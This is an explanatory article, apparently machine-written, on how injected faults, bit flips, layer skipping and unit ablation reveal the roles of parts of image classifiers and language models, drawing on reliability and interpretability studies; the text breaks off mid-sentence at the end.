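# Injected faults as a probe of neural networks: what corrupting neurons, weights and layers reveals about their roles

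## What an injected fault is and what it measures

Fault injection tests a computing system by damaging it on purpose. The experimenter changes a value inside the system while it runs, lets the rest run normally, and compares the output with that of an undamaged run. Engineers use this method to learn how hardware errors affect programs. It can also be used to study what the parts of an artificial neural network do. If corrupting a value changes the network's output, that is evidence that the value affected the output, and the way the output changes is a clue to what the value contributed.

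### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. An activation is the number a network computes at one internal position for one input. In the most basic kind of layer, a hidden neuron (one between the input and output) multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative sums with zero.

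Many image classifiers use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces one activation at each position. These activations form a grid called a feature map, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. Later layers slide their own filters over these maps. At the end, a few ordinary layers turn the last maps into one score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

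A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, whose several "heads" bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden neurons process each token's list separately. After the last block, the model scores every possible next token, adds one to the text and runs again. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) distinguishes the prefill stage, in which the model reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for reuse, from the decode stage, in which it writes the answer token by token. An error can therefore spread forward through the blocks and also affect later tokens, because a wrong token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

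A unit is the part of a network that an experimenter corrupts as a whole, either a single hidden neuron or a whole feature map. The word "neuron" is used less consistently. In *PyTorchFI*, which describes a fault-injection tool, Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues use it for one activation value in a feature map. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silence whole feature maps in their convolutional networks and call them "units", but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) call them "neurons" when describing the same experiments in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. A feature map of 56 by 56 positions contains 3,136 neurons in the first sense but is one neuron in the second, so a finding that "single neurons hardly matter" means very different things in the two literatures.

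### The fault effect

A fault is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight while the rest of the network runs normally. Write u for the corrupted part and M for some measure of the output. The fault effect is then

E(u) = M(faulty run) − M(normal run), averaged over inputs.

Both runs use the same input and, apart from the fault, the same network, so only the fault can cause the difference. But E(u) is defined only once the experimenter has chosen what to corrupt, what to replace it with and which M to measure.

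How far the damage spreads depends on where the fault is injected. A single corrupted activation affects one position for one input. A convolutional filter applies each of its weights at every position, so one corrupted weight disturbs a whole feature map for every image until someone restores it. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, corrupted weights because such faults persist. They studied agents, language models that call tools and act on the results over many steps, and a faulty weight takes part in every step. On a larger scale, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, knocked out up to a quarter of the filters in a layer at once.

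Researchers can also silence the same unit in different ways. Morcos and colleagues held its activation at a fixed value and left the weights alone. Meyes and colleagues set all its incoming weights to zero, which had the same effect in their small digit classifier only because they had trained it without biases (constants that a neuron adds to the sum of its weighted inputs). With a bias, the unit would still output a constant.

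A fault model is the rule that determines the corrupted value. An ablation is a fault that removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Other fault models substitute a random or extreme value, add noise, or flip a bit. Bit flips are the least predictable of these, because the size of the change depends on which bit is flipped. In the common 16-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, and flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives 32,768. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation with the one the same position had on another input. Researchers disagree about whether zero, an average or a value from another input is the right substitute, since each tests something slightly different.

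The crudest measure of a fault's effect on a classifier is the mismatch, a faulty run in which the top answer becomes wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues count mismatches only on images that the undamaged network classifies correctly. A finer measure is the loss change, the difference in the network's error score (cross-entropy) between the normal and the faulty run. For one image, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Suppose a fault in a two-class classifier lowers that probability from 0.7 to 0.4 on one image and from 0.9 to 0.6 on another. The losses rise by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.41, but only the first image is a mismatch, because counting mismatches leaves out damage that doesn't cross a decision boundary.

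Accuracy averaged over all classes can also hide how a fault affects each class. The classifier of Meyes and colleagues recognised 94.6% of handwritten digits. Silencing unit 19 in its first hidden layer lowered its overall accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, with by far the largest drop on the digit 1. Silencing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy more, by 25.4 points, but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

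For language models a common measure is perplexity, which captures how poorly the model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice among 20 tokens. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports perplexity beside accuracy and ROUGE-1, a count of the words that an output shares with a reference text. With agents, M can also be the amount of text the model produces, which affects how much computing a task takes. On a set of smart-home tasks, Rubey and colleagues found that random two-bit weight faults lowered accuracy only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but raised the average amount of text by 51.3%. Across their tasks, nearly all of the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it hit its limit.

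All this is expensive to measure exhaustively. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, point out that a network with 10 million 16-bit weights has 160 million bits that might flip, and each would need its own faulty run. So researchers often turn to an attribution score, a number that credits an input, unit or weight with part of an output, often without injecting any fault. Many such scores start from the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as an activation or weight is changed by a tiny amount. Multiply the gradient by the size of the intended change and the product estimates the fault effect:

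E(u) ≈ (gradient of M at u) × (corrupted value − normal value).

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all positions. The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate over the whole change in value, which is reasonable for a small change but unlikely to hold for a jump from 0.5 to 32,768.

### Overwriting a value in mid-run

Activations do not exist until the network runs, so the experimenter has to alter them during the run. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, allows this through hooks, which are functions it calls whenever a given layer finishes computing. A hook receives the layer's output and can change it before the next layer uses it, so silencing one feature map takes a few lines of code.

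```python
def silence(layer, inputs, output):
    output[:, 17] = 0.0      # every activation in feature map 17

handle = model.conv3.register_forward_hook(silence)
faulty = model(image)
handle.remove()
normal = model(image)
```

Writing `output[:, 17, 4, 9]` instead would change only row 4, column 9 of that map. Mahmoud and colleagues considered two other designs for PyTorchFI, an extra layer after every convolution and a modified version of PyTorch itself, and rejected both as too much work to build in or maintain. Gräfe and colleagues explain that weights need no interception because they exist before the run starts, so the program can edit them first. Their tool generates and saves the complete list of faults in advance (layer, channel, position, and the new value or the bit to flip), so that the same faults can be injected into another version of the network.

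Experiments on language models must also specify when the fault occurs. LLMFI, the injector that Huang and colleagues built, can inject a fault during prefill, at the first output token or at a chosen decoding step. It also makes the model pick the highest-scoring token every time. Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, so two undamaged runs may differ, and E(u) would then include that random variation as well as the fault's effect. Fault effects are harder to isolate in agents. Rubey and colleagues ran each task 8 to 13 times without faults and 15 to 25 times with them, and they still list separating fault effects from ordinary variation as future work.

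Faults injected this way only approximate hardware errors. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024) argues that they ignore how a chip assigns data and operations to its parts, and that most reliability studies accept the resulting inaccuracy for speed. This inaccuracy matters for predicting the failures of a particular chip, but much less for learning what a unit does in the network, because the network is the same on any chip.

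### Does the error matter, and what did the part do?

Reliability engineers want to know how often an error spoils the result. According to *ReaLM* (2025), the most widely used approach is statistical error injection, in which they inject many random faults, usually bit flips, and count the consequences. Which faults are worth trying depends on the hardware. *ReaLM* leaves out memory errors because error-correcting codes deal with them, whereas Rubey and colleagues flip two bits at a time because the codes in current graphics processors correct only one.

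Most such errors don't change the network's decision, and Mahmoud and colleagues give two reasons. A later operation may erase the error. For example, if a fault changes a sum from −3 to −50, ReLU turns both values into zero. The error may also survive but be too small to move the output across a decision boundary. For an engineer, both outcomes are welcome and need no further study.

The other tradition comes from neuroscience. In the 19th century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked particular impairments to damage in specific parts of the brain. In the 20th, Brenda Milner and her colleagues studied patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgery removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) consider the causal link between damage and deficit the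 great strength of this approach. They also list its weaknesses: the patient may have had other problems before the lesion, lesions do not occur at random places, and the brain adapts afterwards.

Artificial networks remove most of these difficulties. Barrett and colleagues stress that researchers can record every activation in one and ablate any unit precisely, which is very hard to do with single neurons in a brain. The undamaged network serves as its own control, and removing the code that injects the fault restores it. A network with frozen weights cannot relearn, but it may still show self-repair, in which later parts of the network respond to the damage and partly recover the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup" attention heads that compensate when another head fails, and cites a case in which the backup replaced about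 70% of the lost contribution. An experimenter who looked only at the final output would have seen only about 30% of what the missing part normally supplied.

### Sensitive, necessary, sufficient, and having a role

Reports of these experiments tend to end with the statement that some unit is "important". That can mean any of four things.

It may mean that the output is *sensitive* to the unit, so corrupting the unit changes the output. This can be true even if the network doesn't need the unit, especially when the fault has an extreme value. A unit that normally contributes nothing can still swamp the next layer when set to 10,000, a value that Mahmoud and colleagues wrote into feature maps to see how a heat map of the image would shift.

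A unit is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without the unit's contribution. Ablation is the natural test, but its result applies only to the inputs and conditions tested. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* makes the same point about the brain, where an area that proves dispensable in one experiment may still matter in other conditions. Self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the ablated unit, is another reason not to read too much into a small effect.

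A unit is *sufficient* if its contribution is enough to produce the behaviour when the rival contributions are missing. In a room with two reading lamps, either one gives enough light to read by, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Unplugging one lamp at a time would suggest that neither does anything. Testing for sufficiency means keeping or restoring the unit's contribution instead of removing it, for instance by patching its normal activation into a run on an input that otherwise spoils the behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, sets all but a few chosen components to zero and checks whether those few reproduce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

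The strongest claim is that a unit has a particular *role*, meaning that it computes some definite thing that the rest of the network then uses. If a house goes cold when its thermostat is removed, that proves the heating needs the thermostat, but not that the thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting. One way to discover that is to warm the sensor with a hand and watch the boiler cut out. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this difference with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that those with no picture all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but is no closer to knowing how the computer works.

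Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same distinction for language models. If changing some activations makes a model refuse requests, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds that setting neurons to zero shows which ones a model relies on, but not whether a description of their function is correct.

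A selective deficit is better evidence of a component's role than a general one. Neuropsychologists put most trust in a double dissociation, which *Methods matter* defines as a pair of lesions, one of which impairs function A but not B, and the other B but not A. Removing unit 19 from the digit classifier mainly impaired recognition of the digit 1, which is half of such a pattern. The unit might detect upright strokes, or it might lower the scores of the digits that compete with 1, and ablating it would look the same in either case. Showing the network upright strokes that belong to other digits, and checking whether the unit responds, would help to tell the two apart.

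## Random faults across networks and layers

Statistical error injection, the usual method in reliability engineering, is a sampling exercise. The experimenter draws a site at random, injects a fault there, records whether the answer changed, and starts again with a new site. After n runs with k mismatches, the estimated mismatch rate is p = k/n. Its 99% error bar, a margin that should take in the true rate in 99 campaigns out of 100, is about

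±2.58 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a rate near 1%, about 16,500 independent runs reduce the margin of error to 0.2 percentage points. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of possible fault sites, so a network with 160 million bits needs no more runs than a small one.

### One flipped bit per run

Mahmoud and colleagues ran such a campaign in 2020 on six classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-19. They quantized the activations to 8 bits, so each became one of 256 whole numbers multiplied by a scale. Each run flipped one bit of one randomly chosen activation. They report more than 107 million runs, with error bars under 0.2%. Slightly under 1% of the flips ended in a mismatch.

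More accurate networks were not consistently more robust. AlexNet classifies images much less accurately than ShuffleNet, yet the two were about equally susceptible to faults. Mahmoud and colleagues took this as a sign that the arrangement of the layers matters. They may be right, but the six networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of any one difference.

The 1% also depends on the number format and on how fault sites are chosen. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps, half the available range, which limits the damage. In a 16-bit floating-point format, one flip can change 0.5 to 32,768. The choice of sites matters because layers differ in size. The first layer of VGG-19 computes 3.2 million activations per image, and the last convolutional layer computes about 100,000. If every activation is equally likely to be chosen, the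 first layer receives about 32 times as many faults as the last convolutional layer. If the program chooses a layer first and then a position within it, both receive about the same number, which may change the mismatch rate for the same network.

A campaign of this size gives a precise rate for the network but reveals almost nothing about any single activation. The convolutional layers of VGG-19 compute about 15 million activations per image, or nearly 120 million bits. If the runs were split evenly among the networks, VGG-19 would get about 18 million, too few to flip most of those bits even once.

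### Why most faults vanish

Mahmoud and colleagues injected their faults into the output of a convolution, before ReLU. Suppose four neighbouring sums there are 7, 2, 5 and −3. ReLU turns the −3 into zero, and max pooling, a common next step that keeps only the largest value of each small block, passes on the 7. Now flip one bit:

| Fault | New value | Output after ReLU and pooling |
|---|---|---|
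| Flip the "4" bit of 2 | 6 | 7 (unchanged) |
| Flip the "64" bit of 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Flip the sign bit of 2 | −126 | 7 (unchanged) |
| Flip the sign bit of −3 | 125 | 125 |

In the usual encoding for signed 8-bit numbers, flipping the sign bit adds or subtracts 128. Both operations are much more likely to discard errors that make a value smaller than errors that make it larger. The table shows that the size of a flip alone doesn't determine whether it has an effect, since flipping the sign bit of the 2 changes that number the most but has no effect.

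The next layer dilutes any error that gets through. In a layer with 256 incoming feature maps and 3-by-3 filters, each sum has 2,304 terms, and the corrupted value affects at most one of them. Networks that average each final map over its whole area shrink the error again. The remaining error changes the answer only if it closes the gap between the winning class and the runner-up. If their scores are 12.0 and 9.5, a fault that lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1 does not change the answer.

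Training can change how often this happens. Mahmoud and colleagues trained an AlexNet on small images with a method that penalises the network if a slight change to the input could alter its decision. Its first two layers became up to four times less vulnerable to internal faults, but its accuracy fell by about 3%. They also trained a ResNet-18 while injecting random values into its activations. In 24 million later injections it made 7,701 errors, compared with 10,543 for a copy trained normally. Both rates are below 0.05%, far lower than the 1% in the ImageNet campaign, so neither figure applies to neural networks in general.

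The effect of a fault also depends on the network's task. When the same researchers put a random value into every layer of YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in a picture, it reported many objects that weren't there. A detector makes a separate decision at each of many places in the image, so a fault has many more chances to change one.

*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers on small devices, gives the clearest figures on how the position of a flipped bit affects accuracy. Its networks used 16-bit integers, and each weight or activation under test had a 10% chance of one flipped bit. The five networks averaged 80.4% accuracy both when undamaged and with flips among the lowest four bits, which are worth 1 to 8 steps each. Flips among the five highest bits below the sign bit, worth 1,024 to 16,384 steps each, reduced the average to 54.7%, and sign-bit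 flips reduced it to 46.4%.

A random choice among all 16 bits gave 47.5%, although many of those flips must have landed on harmless bits. MobileNetV2 did slightly worse with random flips (70.3%) than with flips restricted to the high bits (72.8%) or to the sign (74.7%). Debnath and colleagues don't explain this result, which is a reason not to predict the damage from the size of the flip alone.

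### Faults confined to one layer

Debnath and colleagues wanted to divide a network between two chips in a way that limits the harm from hardware faults, and for this they needed to know which layers are fragile. They injected faults into one layer at a time, with a 1% chance for each weight or activation in it, and measured accuracy on 512 ImageNet images. The sensitivity score of a layer is its average loss of accuracy over N = 50 trials:

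S = (1/N) × Σ (accuracy without faults − accuracy in trial k).

They repeated this for seven fault modes (low bits, high bits, sign bit, random bit, and three they call burst, structured and targeted), for weights and for activations, and averaged everything into one score per layer. The layers with the highest scores were these:

| Network | Undamaged accuracy | Most sensitive layers, with the score in percentage points |
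|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.1% | Conv2 (57.85), Conv1 (36.35) |
| SqueezeNet | 67.4% | Conv1 (31.53), two parts of the Fire2 module (24.05 and 19.01) |
| ResNet-18 | 85.2% | Conv1 (39.25), first convolutions of two early blocks (15.89 and 12.70) |
| VGG16 | 87.9% | FC8, the final classifier layer (18.25), Conv1_2 (15.14) |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | Convolutions in bottlenecks 2, 7 and 14 (20.37, 18.36 and 17.63) |

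Early convolutions are the most sensitive layers in three of the five networks. In VGG16 the last layer is the most sensitive, and in MobileNetV2 the sensitive layers are at several depths.

The scores have some practical use. With 10% random faults, dividing the networks without considering reliability gave 47.5% average accuracy. Considering faults but treating all layers as equally fragile raised this to 55.0%, and using the measured scores raised it to 57.3%, so most of the gain came from considering faults at all.

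The scores are weaker evidence of what the layers do, because a layer can score highly for reasons unrelated to its function, such as its size. Every number in a layer has the same chance of corruption, so a bigger layer receives more flips. The standard AlexNet has about 307,000 weights in Conv2 and 37.7 million in its first fully connected layer, FC6, where each neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs. A 1% fault rate corrupts about 3,100 weights in Conv2 and 377,000 in FC6. Yet Conv2 has the highest score and FC6 isn't among the top two, so the number of corrupted weights can't explain the ranking. However, Conv2 computes about 140,000 activations per image, while FC6 computes only 4,096. The published score combines weight faults with activation faults, so size may still have contributed to Conv2's high score. Injecting the same number of flips into every layer would show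 how much size contributed.

The range of numbers in a layer also affects how sensitive it appears to faults. Suppose most activations in two layers lie near 0.5, but the largest is 100 in one layer and 1 in the other, and each layer's number format just covers its own range. Flipping the highest bit below the sign then changes a value by about 50 in the first layer and about 0.5 in the second. The first layer would look far more sensitive because of a single large value.

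A layer's position also affects how much harm a fault does. FC8 in VGG16 outputs the class scores, so no later ReLU or pooling step can remove an error there. AlexNet's layers form a plain chain, so all information about the image has to pass through every layer, including Conv2. If low-bit faults did as little harm in Conv2 as in the whole network, the other six fault modes must have lowered accuracy by about 67 points on average, to near 10%. But corrupting any layer in such a chain that badly should ruin the output, whatever the layer computes.

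Averaging removes most of what might have indicated the layer's role. A score of 10 can mean a loss of 10 points in every trial, or a loss of 50 points in one trial out of five and none in the rest. The loss can come from all classes equally or from a few. The average also hides differences within the layer, which can be large. HarDNN, a fault-injection study of feature maps, found that a few maps account for most of the vulnerability.

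### Resetting trained layers

In an older experiment, the training procedure determined the size of the fault. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and then replaced all the weights in one layer, without retraining afterwards. Re-initialization restores the random weights that the layer had before training, while re-randomization draws new ones from the same distribution. They called a layer "ambient" if replacing its weights made almost no difference, and "critical" otherwise.

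In a small network with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. When the layers were instead given back their random weights from before training, only the first was critical. Neither set of random weights contains information about the training images. A plausible reason for the difference is that the other layers had adjusted to the original weights during training and could still use their output. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between how far a layer's weights had moved in training and how robust the layer was.

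An ambient layer is therefore not necessarily idle, because an idle layer could also be given fresh random weights without harm. Re-initialization measures how much the network depends on the changes training made to a layer, while ablation measures how much it depends on the layer's output. The results also depend on the task and on spare capacity. Upper layers were more robust in wider networks, and the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are harder to classify than digits.

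In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lower layers were critical and the upper ones mostly ambient. Debnath and colleagues found that the final layer of VGG16 was the most sensitive to flipped bits, which is almost the reverse. The two studies used different images, so the comparison isn't clean. Their faults also differed greatly, since resetting a weight to its random value from before training leaves it small, while flipping a high bit can make it very large.

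In ResNets, Zhang and colleagues instead found the critical blocks spread through the network. Each block has a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output, so the block only computes a correction. The critical blocks were typically those where the size of the feature maps changes and the input can't pass through unaltered. The network tolerated even fresh random weights in most other blocks. Resetting one of these at a time in ResNet-152 raised the average error on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to 8.74%, and on ImageNet from 31.74% to 32.42%.

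ResNet-152 needed these blocks for ImageNet, where its error was 41.50% when Zhang and colleagues trained it without any of them. The blocks were mostly unnecessary for CIFAR-10, where the error was 9.23%. Resetting them one at a time had not revealed this difference, because it gave almost the same result on both tasks.

### Skipping and swapping layers in language models

Transformers also have skip connections, which makes it possible to remove a whole layer (here, a full block of attention and MLP) and still run the model. Write x for the list of numbers that reaches two neighbouring layers, and a and b for the corrections that they compute. The possible runs are:

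- normal: x + a(x) + b(x + a(x))
- first layer skipped: x + b(x)
- layers swapped: x + b(x) + a(x + b(x))

Skipping a layer removes its contribution, while swapping two layers keeps both contributions but gives each layer a different input from the one it had in training. If a swap has little effect, the simplest explanation is that neither layer's contribution depends much on the other's, though both may still be necessary.

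*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial in its deletion test, and that removing any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. It also notes that earlier researchers had found the first layer exceptionally important in ResNets, and that convolutional networks without skip connections lack this robustness to deletion.

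Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped and swapped layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy. That range can't include the first layer, where both interventions were catastrophic and left the models uncertain among many tokens. Middle layers were robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than skipping one. Swapping the last two layers ruined the Pythia models' predictions but left those of the GPT-2 models mostly intact. The later conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, says that intervening on the early and final layers does the most damage.

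Layer size also complicates this comparison. GPT-2 withstood the interventions better than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suspect this is partly because each GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of about 30 million each, while the Pythia model of similar total size has 24 layers of about 50 million each. They also mention that GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which may have encouraged redundancy.

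Newer models show a less regular pattern. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed single layers from several models and measured the rise in perplexity on encyclopedia text. Counting layers from zero, the results for two models with 8 billion parameters include:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | layer 1: +23.0%; layer 6: +73.9%; layer 7: +9.6% | layer 17: +2.5% | layer 32: +11.2% |
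| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | layer 2: +24.1%; layer 3: +20.2% | layer 11: +9.2% | layer 25: +9.2% |

In the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, removing layer 5, 13 or 15 worsened performance by 5.1% to 6.5%. The larger models were tested on only 5,000 words of text, so small differences in their results are weak evidence.

The figures for layers 6 and 7 of Qwen3 are the most informative. Removing layer 6 did almost eight times as much harm as removing layer 7, and neither depth nor size can explain the difference, because the layers are adjacent and have the same design and size. Numerical range might explain it. When Garcia copied weights between layer 6 and each of its neighbours, at least one direction gave a non-finite result, which hints at extreme values in that part of the model. Checking this would require examining the activations.

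Garcia argues that layers that look redundant in one test may not in another. He scored pairs of layers by how much the model's predictions changed when he swapped the two, and again when he overwrote one with a copy of the other. He then used each ranking to choose three layers to remove. In Qwen3, he removed layers 15, 17 and 20 based on the swap ranking, which raised perplexity by 10.2%. Removing layers 28, 31 and 32, based on the copy ranking, raised it by 48.1%. In Llama, the two rankings also led him to remove different layers, but the increases were nearly equal, at 40.3% and 39.1%. A copy test measures whether one layer can replace another, not whether the model can work without it. Later layers may also compensate for a removed layer, which would keep the increase in perplexity small.

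Lad and colleagues also hypothesized that a language model works in four stages. It first joins the pieces of words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the choice. Skipping layers supports only part of this hypothesis. It shows that the model is fragile at both ends and robust in the middle, but the two central stages are both robust, so locating the boundary between them requires other evidence. Lad and colleagues placed it about halfway through the model, around where they began to find neurons that raise the probability of particular next tokens. When they converted the model's intermediate states into predictions, these also came little closer to the final answer before that point.

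They also caution that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. In Qwen3, the 2.5% rise from removing layer 17 corresponds to an average extra loss of 0.025 per token. That could come from slight harm to every token, or from an extra loss of 1.25 on just 2% of the tokens, which would cut the probability of the correct token in those places to less than a third of its normal value.

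## Silencing one unit at a time in trained classifiers

Silencing units one at a time gives finer evidence than disrupting a whole layer, which mixes the contributions of hundreds of units. It also lets researchers test the assumption behind much interpretability work that the units worth studying are those that respond strongly to one class of input and weakly to the others. Since 2018, several groups have disagreed about whether such units matter to the network, and much of their disagreement comes from differences in what they measured after silencing a unit.

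### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly a unit favours one class with an index modelled on those used in neuroscience. They averaged the unit's activation over the test images of each class. For a feature map, they first averaged over all its positions. Write μ_max for the highest of these class averages and μ_rest for the mean activation across all the other classes. Then

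selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Activations can't be negative after ReLU, so the index lies between 0 and 1. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that is active for only one class scores 1.

A unit with a low index can still carry a lot of information about the class. Suppose a unit's averages for ten classes are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Its index is only (10 − 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.33, although its activation would help tell all ten classes apart. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The results were similar.

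### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied a small network with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They silenced units by setting their activations to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting a feature map to its average value did more damage than setting it to zero, which is surprising because the average is a more typical value for most units.

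One way to measure how much a network relies on its individual units is to silence more and more of them in random order and plot accuracy against the number silenced. The area under this curve is larger if the network keeps its accuracy as more units are silenced. In one experiment, some networks were trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise because the labels are unrelated to the images. These networks lost accuracy on their training images faster than networks trained on the true labels.

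The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood silencing better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy (1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly). When Morcos and colleagues drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was among the best five 83% of the time. So silencing units can be used to estimate how well a network generalizes without held-out test images, at least on small image sets like this one.

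Morcos and colleagues next tested whether more selective units were more important, measuring a unit's importance by the rise in test loss after silencing it. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, silencing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than silencing others. They concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance. They also suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that explaining a network through such units may be misleading.

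The correlation of −0.428 is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Silencing units also did more damage in early layers, while selectivity rose with depth. Pooling units from all layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance are unrelated within each layer.

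Arithmetic also gives a reason to expect selective units to have small effects on overall performance. A unit with a selectivity of 1 already outputs zero for every image outside its preferred class, so silencing it can affect only images of that class. If all classes have the same number of test images, misclassifying every image of the preferred class would lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and by 0.1 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

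### Losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, 2018) repeated the experiment but recorded the loss of accuracy for each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs covering 365 kinds of scene, and silenced each unit by setting its weights and bias to zero.

One feature map in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds most strongly to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes, so a drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 73 points summed over all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Silencing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall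 class by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

In the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, silencing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. But in the last of these layers, more than half of the units, when silenced individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points.

The worst loss among 365 classes will sometimes be large even if the damage falls on classes at random, so Zhou and colleagues compared silencing units with removing random directions from the layer's activations. At any position in a layer, the activations form a list with one number per unit. They applied a random rotation, which turns this list into an equally long list of mixtures of all the units, then set one mixture to zero and reversed the rotation. Silencing units caused larger worst-class losses than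 removing random directions, so the class-specific damage isn't just a result of looking at many classes.

Silencing more selective units caused larger drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class and smaller drops in overall accuracy. The small effect on overall accuracy agrees with what Morcos and colleagues had found, but it is not a reason to dismiss selective units, because individual classes depend on them. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both drops.

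Selectivity was worse at predicting which class silencing a unit would damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38.1% of units from two other networks, and adding two other descriptions of the unit's responses raised this only to 39.1%. This is much better than guessing uniformly among the 365 classes, but still wrong for about six units in ten, so reliably identifying the most damaged class requires silencing the unit.

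### Naming units, then removing them

Classes are a coarse vocabulary for describing units. A scene classifier may have a unit for beds although "bed" isn't one of its classes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a method called network dissection to give units such labels. They ran it on a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 1% of image positions, and they called the positions above that level its active region. A separate network marked where each of 1,825 concepts (objects, parts, materials and colours) appears in the same images. The match between a unit and a concept is

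IoU = P(unit active **and** concept present) / P(unit active **or** concept present),

where the probabilities run over all positions in all the images. IoU stands for "intersection over union". Each unit gets the label of its best-matching concept. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes, although the training labels only named places such as airfields and hangars.

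Bau and colleagues then silenced units to find out whether the network used them. They scored each class on a balanced two-way test, in which the network has to tell that class from all others and guessing gives 50%. The four units whose individual removal most damaged the class "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing more of the layer gave these results:

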